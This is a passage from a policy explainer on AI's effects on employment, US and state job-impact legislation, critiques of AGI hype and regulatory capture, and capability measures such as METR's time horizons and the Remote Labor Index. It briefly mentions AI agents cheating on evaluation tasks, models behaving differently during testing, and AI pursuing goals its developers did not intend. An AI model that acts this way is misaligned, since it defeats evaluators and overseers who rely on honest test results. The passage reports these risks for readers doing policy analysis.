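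Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment, using a government household survey. They found no spike among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no statistically significant increase in 2026.

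Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant reduces employment in an exposed occupation without being unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also studied recent graduates in general, many of whom do less exposed work. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues similarly found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

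Announced layoffs look more dramatic. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. That is 21% of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, but less than 0.1% of the labour force. The count also relies on employers' own explanations, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, though he invests in technology companies and has an interest in defending AI.

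Economists disagree about how much AI has affected employment. Fairlie and Wu list four recent groups of researchers who found sizeable declines in young workers' employment or hiring, or related changes in unemployment claims, and four who found limited effects or other explanations. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant effect on the labour market as a whole. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, though hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

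People may still disagree about job losses as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The expert groups expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how quickly it would arrive.

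### From predictions to bills

Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner are trying to get better evidence through the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforces to the Department of Labor every quarter. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, announced a House version in June. Several states have already acted, mostly by changing the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs.

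| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley bill | Quarterly reports on AI's effects on jobs | Still before Congress in December 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Employers must give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs | Signed in September; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York layoff notices | Employers disclose whether layoffs are related to AI | In use since 2025 |
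| New York AI Labor Information Act | Private employers report how AI affects their workforces | Waiting for the governor's signature in late August |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices address AI's role; employers disclose AI use in hiring | In force since October |
| Kelly bill | AI companies pay for training and a stronger safety net | Introduced in September |
| Wyden bill | Longer and broader unemployment benefits | Introduced in October |

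New York's experience shows that a disclosure rule can achieve little. Giella reports that no employer there had cited AI in a layoff notice in the year since the change. Either AI wasn't causing layoffs in New York or employers weren't admitting it, and the notices don't show which. Layoff notices also miss the jobs that employers stop filling, where the evidence of an effect on young workers is strongest. According to MeriTalk, the Warner–Hawley bill would cover unfilled positions. That would be an improvement, but a company would still have to decide whether AI was the reason it left a post empty.

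Hawley used Amodei's figure to promote this bill, but the case for it doesn't depend on the figure being right, because reliable data is most useful when nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes similar interest from both parties and reports experts' view that the biggest effect may be changes to people's tasks rather than mass unemployment.

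Senator Ron Wyden's bill also avoids relying on a forecast. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If the mass layoffs never came, the government wouldn't have to pay for most of the extra weeks. But a national threshold is badly suited to a problem concentrated among people in their early twenties, who could struggle for years without pushing the overall rate close to 8.5%.

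Other proposals need money straight away. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax technology companies to create an "AI Horizon Fund", according to supporters quoted in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Amodei has suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and more recently wage insurance and a universal basic income. The Sanders report proposed a robot tax and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. It also called for the repeal of a 1947 labour law, though the merits of repeal don't depend on whether AI eliminates 10 million jobs or 97 million.

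CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the lawmakers' bills focus on training. Retraining is popular, but its success depends on how programs are designed. Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, supports government-funded retraining and cited US aid for workers displaced by trade with Mexico and Canada, but conceded that the aid had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

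### Do bigger or earlier losses increase support for policy?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more government action when they are told that AI will cause job losses sooner. They told some of 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three warnings increased concern but had no effect on policy preferences. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. A forecast of transformative AI by 2026 may have seemed too far-fetched at the time to influence anyone.

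In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy fictitious political statements about automation and AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Because the pessimistic statement combined a prediction with a promise, the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from fear of losing jobs.

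All three statements, even the optimistic and balanced ones, slightly increased support for redistribution. About 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found in *The End of Work Feels Near* that giving Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects reduced their concerns, though their reactions depended on what they already believed.

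Neither Menon and Zhang nor Battiston and colleagues varied the number of jobs at stake, so their results can't show whether "97 million" persuades people more than "10 million" would. Many voters may already want policymakers to act. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found in a June 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans that 40% wanted policymakers to tax AI companies and data centres and share the money with the public, while 37% wanted free retraining. Only 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Respondents could choose several options and didn't have to consider the costs.

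### Marketing or early warning

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse AI companies of "just hyping it up", and replies that these critics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. This is a good reason to investigate a prediction, but it applies equally to alarming claims that are false.

The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei gave the Axios interview after spending the day on stage promoting new models, and software that could replace half of a company's junior staff would be very valuable. But the token tax would cost Anthropic money. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei's more reassuring message in May may also have been convenient, because Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulatory questions. If either message could serve the company, guessing at Amodei's motives won't settle which is correct. Sanders had no AI product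 to sell, but his staff's estimate is still unreliable.

An uncertain warning can be useful if preparing takes a long time. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007, so a rate of 4.2% in June 2026 doesn't rule out Amodei's scenario, which has until May 2030 to come true. The Sanders report points out that the pandemic exposed serious weaknesses in unemployment insurance. Even a legislator who thinks Amodei is probably wrong would have good reason to repair the system before the next crisis, since recessions have other causes.

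False alarms also do harm. A student who gives up on accountancy because a chatbot gave it a score of 64% may regret it, and legislators who prepare for a disaster that doesn't happen may ignore the next warning. Forecasters could reduce this harm by publishing their methods and making shorter-term predictions that others can check. McCrory has at least made a shorter-term prediction. In July 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, so Congress will have some evidence about that forecast long before Amodei's deadline.

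## Comparing AI with corporations, and doubts about companies' motives

Arguments about AI companies often mix up three claims: that corporations are already a kind of superintelligence, that advanced AI will be like a new country, and that companies talk about AGI to attract money or shape regulation. These claims need different evidence. For example, a legislator can believe that companies have selfish reasons to talk about AGI and still think that AI is dangerous.

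### Corporations as "slow AI"

In December 2017 two science fiction writers compared corporations with superintelligent machines. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI system that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this plausible because their own companies behave much the same way, pursuing growth without asking whether it is a good idea. He worried less about AI than about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

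Stross (2017), in a speech to a computer security conference in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". In his account, a corporation has its own goals and replaces employees much as a body replaces cells. Whatever it sells, it also has to make money, because otherwise it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will take it over. AI researchers would call making money an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal.

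The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described something similar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "collective superintelligence" would consist of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperformed any existing system in many general fields. Bostrom didn't think present-day organisations came close. A company can build an airliner, which no individual could, because people can divide the work. But a thousand ordinary physicists might never have thought of general relativity, and a publishing company doesn't write better novels than its best author.

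| Feature | Corporations | Advanced AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that differ from the public's | Profit can conflict with the public interest | Training can produce goals that developers didn't intend | Yes |
| Abilities beyond any one person | Mainly in work that people can divide up | Potentially in any intellectual work | Partly |
| Speed | Limited by employees and meetings | Can be many times faster than people | No |
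| Copying | A new branch needs new staff | A new copy needs only enough computers | No |
| Workers who can refuse | Nearly all work depends on them | Few people need to be involved once it is running | Less and less, as companies automate |
| Control through law | Courts can fine or dissolve a company | Courts have to act on the people and companies responsible | Partly |

The comparison is most useful for explaining how a system can do harm without malice. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted this part of it in his reply to Chiang, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. The example also weakens Chiang's argument that a truly intelligent machine would have the insight to question what it was doing.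 Chiang acknowledges that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. A superintelligent system might similarly understand what people want and have no reason to care.

Alexander's main objection was that AI's resemblance to corporations isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Chiang's separate reason for doubt was that AI in 2017 couldn't do much in the physical world, but that was a judgement about the technology of the time.

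The most important difference between AI and corporations for policy is speed, and Stross thought that law would cope even less well with real AI than with corporations. By the time the European Union's highest court ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company was eight years old and had spread around the world. In those eight years, a company whose AI staff worked ten times as fast as people could do 80 years of work.

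Companies also depend on employees, who can resign, complain or refuse. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But this check is weakening as companies automate more of their work, which also makes them more like the AI they are compared with. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei (2026) in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

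The comparison points towards policies that governments already use on companies, such as antitrust law, safety rules and limits on lobbying. Stross cites cars as a partial success, because regulation has made them much safer since the 1950s, when they had no standard seat belts. But company law offers little help with preventing the theft of a model or detecting whether it behaves differently during testing. The comparison can also support opposite conclusions. One legislator may feel reassured that society has survived corporations for centuries, while another may conclude that a society which struggles to control slow, human-run organisations has no hope of controlling faster AI systems.

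### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei prefers to compare advanced AI with a country. In a 2024 essay he described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he wrote that it would probably exist if current trends continued for another year or two, and warned that Congress can take several years to act.

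The image conveys scale well. Someone who pictures AGI as one very clever chatbot may not see why a defence ministry should care about it, but would immediately see why a foreign country with millions of brilliant scientists matters. The image also helps people understand that AI's effects depend on how many copies a company can afford to run, as well as on how clever each copy is.

The word "geniuses" suggests independent people who are good at everything. Copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so asking ten of them to check a design is not like getting ten separate opinions. Current models are also much better at some tasks than others.

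"Country" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests a sovereign power with its own government. A data centre belongs to a company and stands on the territory of a state, which can inspect it or cut off its electricity. As long as people control the system, legislators should ask who gives the geniuses their orders, but the word "country" obscures that question. It also makes AI sound like a matter for diplomats and generals, so listeners may not think of consumer protection or competition law.

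Finally, the image can make progress sound faster than it would be. Suppose a new drug takes four years of research and planning and six years of clinical trials. If AI does the research and planning ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 6.4, not to one. Amodei's 2024 essay discussed such limits, including slow experiments and human institutions, but people who hear only the phrase won't know that.

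### AGI as a promise to investors

AI companies have a financial reason to talk about AGI whether or not they expect it soon. As explained in Salon (2026), investors pay far less for a company once it stops growing, because a share is a claim on future earnings. An investor who wants an 8% yearly return would pay about $125 billion for a company that will earn $10 billion every year forever, but about $333 billion if those earnings were going to grow by 5% a year. A technology firm that already has nearly all the customers it can get therefore benefits from promising a new market.

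The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that AI will replace workers, and that employers will keep half of the saved wages and pay the AI companies the other half. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft defined AGI by its profits.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this promise also lasts unusually long. Ordinary hype tends to rise quickly and end in disappointment. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now and investment can continue. A company that promises AGI can also avoid clear failure by changing what it means by the word, which a company that promises a new kind of insulin can't do. On this account, even warnings of extinction help investors present a risky bet as a duty to protect humanity.

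This is a good explanation of how belief in AGI could survive repeated disappointments. It is weaker as an account of what has happened, because Belsunces Gonçalves relies on statements by AGI's promoters, which can't show what investors would have done without hearing them. The paper also says that AGI is not technically feasible, which is harder to defend after the progress of 2026. Some promises now also have dates, so anyone can check them. Amodei's "year or two" for the arrival of the country of geniuses ends in mid-2028.

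### Amodei's proposals and "regulatory capture"

Some critics also suspect that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to get regulation that suits them. They call this regulatory capture, a term that usually means an industry gains control of its regulator. Stross notes that governments often recruit regulators from the industry because few other people understand it, and that these regulators may then keep new competitors out or remove safeguards. In arguments about AI, critics usually use the term to mean that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

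OpenAI's requests have changed with the political climate. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models (Axios, *AI leaders*, 2023). Two years later he and other executives pressed for minimal regulation (Axios, 2025), and in September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic has been more consistent. It criticised a proposed moratorium on AI regulation as "too blunt" and later endorsed a major California bill (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025).

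On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier models, which gave both sides something more specific to argue about. The table uses details from Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and its last column is an inference about who would bear the cost.

| Principle | What the law would require | Who would find it hardest |
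|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small developers, if the law covers them |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders; the government could block training, internal use or release | Small developers, and any company with a dangerous model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with roughly the access employees have | Small developers |
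| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help build the next one | The leading companies |
| Pacing the frontier | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | The leading companies, and perhaps rivals trying to catch up |

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about fixed costs. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

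The objection matters only if the law applies to the smaller company, which depends largely on the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks criticised a bill he said Anthropic had written. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. The Sanders–Casar bill also uses the 10²⁵ threshold. Sacks therefore has a good case for a higher threshold, or for exempting companies with little revenue. However, a higher threshold would leave out some smaller models that people can download and modify, and AI safety advocates worry about those too.

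Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can thrive even when new companies find it almost impossible to enter.

Sacks's alternative is voluntary restraint and product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products. Sacks reportedly told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies more careful, but compensation comes after the harm, and a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted it.

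Voluntary restraint has a different weakness. Stanton quotes Amodei's view that the "defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic itself waits 14 days before a new model does research on improving future models, while Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic's wait may be shorter because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, or because Anthropic is less committed to waiting than it sounds.

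### What a motive can and cannot show

Chiang considered whether warnings about superintelligence were a ploy to distract people from what technology companies were doing. He decided that the fears were probably genuine, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from a distraction, was "pretty complacent about AI". This is still a fair point, because one would expect Meta to warn of catastrophe too if such warnings were simply good for business. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier", while Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown and was surprised that the debate was so full of "doom".

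Many warnings also come from people who don't profit from them. Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that Bostrom, then an Oxford professor, and other thinkers outside the technology industry developed these concerns before Silicon Valley took them up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on the company's business, and Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic. The halt that PauseAI wants would be unlikely to help AI companies.

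Independent warnings don't show that the companies' own motives are pure. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe the supporters of laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers because the bans shut down their legal competition for a day. An AI safety law could also have both moral and self-interested supporters and still be a good law.

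Anthropic's motives are especially hard to infer from its behaviour, because its stated mission and its commercial interest both give it a reason to build the best model. Amodei argues that the company can raise standards across the industry more effectively when it is in the lead, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders would need the company's internal records to judge how much. Sacks has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist in an industry where start-ups would bear some of the costs of regulation.

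If a company has a suspect motive for warning about AI, its warning should count for less, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company would warn about it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the legislator's estimate to about 27%. If the company would be equally likely to give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, and accusing them of hype doesn't imply that they are.

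### Effects on decision-makers

It is unclear how much these ideas influence policy. The experiments by Schiff and Schiff, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues tested other messages about AI, not the comparison with corporations, the "country of geniuses" or the accusation of hype.

Policymakers' reactions to a description of AI may also depend on who gives it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington, which could reflect dislike of the executives or disagreement with what they say. An experiment could separate the two by giving congressional aides a description of advanced AI and attributing it at random to an executive or an academic. The description would compare AI to a corporation for some aides and to a country for others, but would otherwise be the same. The aides could then be asked whether they would put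 antitrust enforcement, export controls or model testing first.

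## Measures of AI capability that non-specialists can use

Comparing advanced AI to a corporation or a country may help a legislator picture it, but doesn't show how close current models are to it. To measure that, researchers grade models on scales, time people on the tasks that models attempt, or give models paid work and judge the results. The same model can look almost as capable as a person by one method and quite limited by another, so a minister who hears a score should ask what the researchers compared the model with.

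### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale called Levels of AGI in 2023. It grades AI systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks they can do to that standard. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the scale to the engineering standard that grades self-driving cars by how much of the driving they do.

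| Level | Standard | Narrow AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | Matches the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | Matches the top 1% of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players |
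| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches one of the higher levels by meeting that level's standard on most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scale. The scale lets a government plan for Competent AGI without first deciding whether that is "real" AGI.

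The word "most" can mislead, however. Suppose a system matches the top 10% of skilled adults on 60 out of 100 tasks, but only an unskilled person on the other 40. The system is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if it means at least 80%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

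In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report what share of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, this method keeps the ten results separate, so readers can see a low result for learning even when the result for reasoning is high.

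Levels of AGI also uses a different comparison group. It compares AI with skilled adults, while the follow-up compares it with adults in general. A system could beat the median adult on all ten faculties and still be worse at contract law than nearly every lawyer. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems because several faculties, such as learning and social cognition, still lack good tests. They also warn that testing a system's thinking abilities does not replace trying it on the work it will do.

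### The OECD's indicators

In June 2025, the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy democracies, released its AI Capability Indicators, a scale designed for policymakers. The indicators cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, manipulating objects, and robotic intelligence. The OECD also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the release.

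Each ability has five levels, from very basic functions at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A minister can therefore see at a glance that AI is better at language than at handling objects, which would not be obvious from a list of benchmark scores. The OECD says that benchmark results are unclear to people who aren't AI experts, and that even researchers can't easily tell what the results mean for real work.

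In its 2025 release, the OECD rated no ability above level 3. Those ratings describe the systems of late 2024, before AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, so readers who treat them as current will probably underrate AI's problem solving. The upper levels are also harder to assess because, as the OECD acknowledges, researchers often lack adequate tests for them.

In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to compare AI with occupations. For each ability, it measured the gap between what a job requires and what AI can do. Jobs with smaller gaps are more exposed to AI. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Food preparation probably ranks this high because it requires little of most of the nine abilities, not because robots are good at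 it.

A total can also hide which abilities are holding AI back. Suppose AI is two levels short of what one job requires in handling objects, and one level short of what another job requires in each of language and problem solving. Both jobs have a total gap of two, but a better language model would help only with the second. Like other exposure scores, the measure isn't a forecast of job losses, as OECD (2026) acknowledges.

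### METR's time horizon

Scales that sort AI into levels are too coarse to show how fast it is improving. The best-known measure for tracking this is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times for each task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. The curve has this formula:

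success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. log₂ counts doublings, and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so for a one-hour task we multiply 0.6 by 4 to get 2.4. Exp(−2.4) is about 0.09, and 1 divided by 1.09 is about 0.92, so the model has about a 92% chance of success. The table gives the results for other tasks.

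| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

### What "16 hours" does not mean

The model in the example fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. A minister who hears "16 hours" could easily imagine an official who works for two days without supervision and gets everything right. The model's success rate rises to 80% on tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours. If a ministry gave it 100 one-hour tasks, it would get about eight wrong, and the ministry might have to check all 100 to find them.

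In a list of common misreadings of the measure, one of its creators points out that some work isn't worth automating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026). In the example, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 11 minutes. That figure is unreliable because METR would need far more tasks to measure success rates so close to 100%.

The 16 hours is also the person's time, not the model's. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

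A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A ministry with a regular two-hour task should therefore try the model on that task several times instead of relying on the average.

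Journalists sometimes report a longer horizon as a general gain in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. If the horizon in the example doubled to 32 hours and the slope stayed the same, success on one-hour tasks would rise from 92% to 95%, and on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 65%. These improvements are useful, but few people would say they make the AI twice as good.

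Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on, so a horizon for programming can't be applied to nursing or diplomacy. METR's main set of tasks mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on one difficult test of this skill, taking about 40 minutes per task. For making coffee in the real world, the creator's list put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

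### The latest horizons and the doubts about them

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | About a work week | Not given in press reports |

The intervals are wide because METR had too few difficult tasks. A test can locate a model's limit only if the model passes some tasks and fails others, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) had already expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

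On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). In January, Cotra had expected models to handle tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

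For planning, the rate at which the horizon grows matters more than any single model's horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, it becomes about 3.3 times as long in a year. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would become about ten times as long in a year.

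The doubling time is also better established than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because people differ so much in how long they take to complete tasks. A horizon of 40 hours could be as little as 17 hours or as much as 92. In the November update, most of the human times are estimates, so the new figures may be no more precise than the old ones.

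The formula also treats every doubling as equally difficult, which seems to be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who sees rapid progress through an easy range could overestimate how quickly AI will progress through the next one.

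A bigger doubt is whether progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, but staff didn't consider any of the designs good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them.

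Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI does much worse at ordinary work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the companies' data on how well AI does the tasks their staff give it. By Naam's calculation, the 80% horizon for this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's.

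This comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The longer horizons were also estimated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. But even if the true gap were a quarter as large, a minister who relied on METR's chart and expected AI to do a day's office work would be badly disappointed.

The choice of success rate also affects when a government should act. Sarma and colleagues' trigger for reviewing plans is software projects lasting several weeks, and it needs a stated success rate. With the slope in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a trigger that requires 80% success would be met about eight months later than one that requires 50%.

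### Paid projects and an employer's standard

Other researchers test whether AI can do work that someone would pay for, without measuring how long the work takes humans. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

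The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, and Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Some of this large increase came from better software for running the models, but that distinction doesn't matter to a client.

The index is much more informative for a labour minister than a mathematics benchmark would be, but its score counts projects rather than hours or pay, and partial success earns no credit. An agent that did 90% of every project well and the rest badly could score zero, even though a freelancer who used it might work several times faster.

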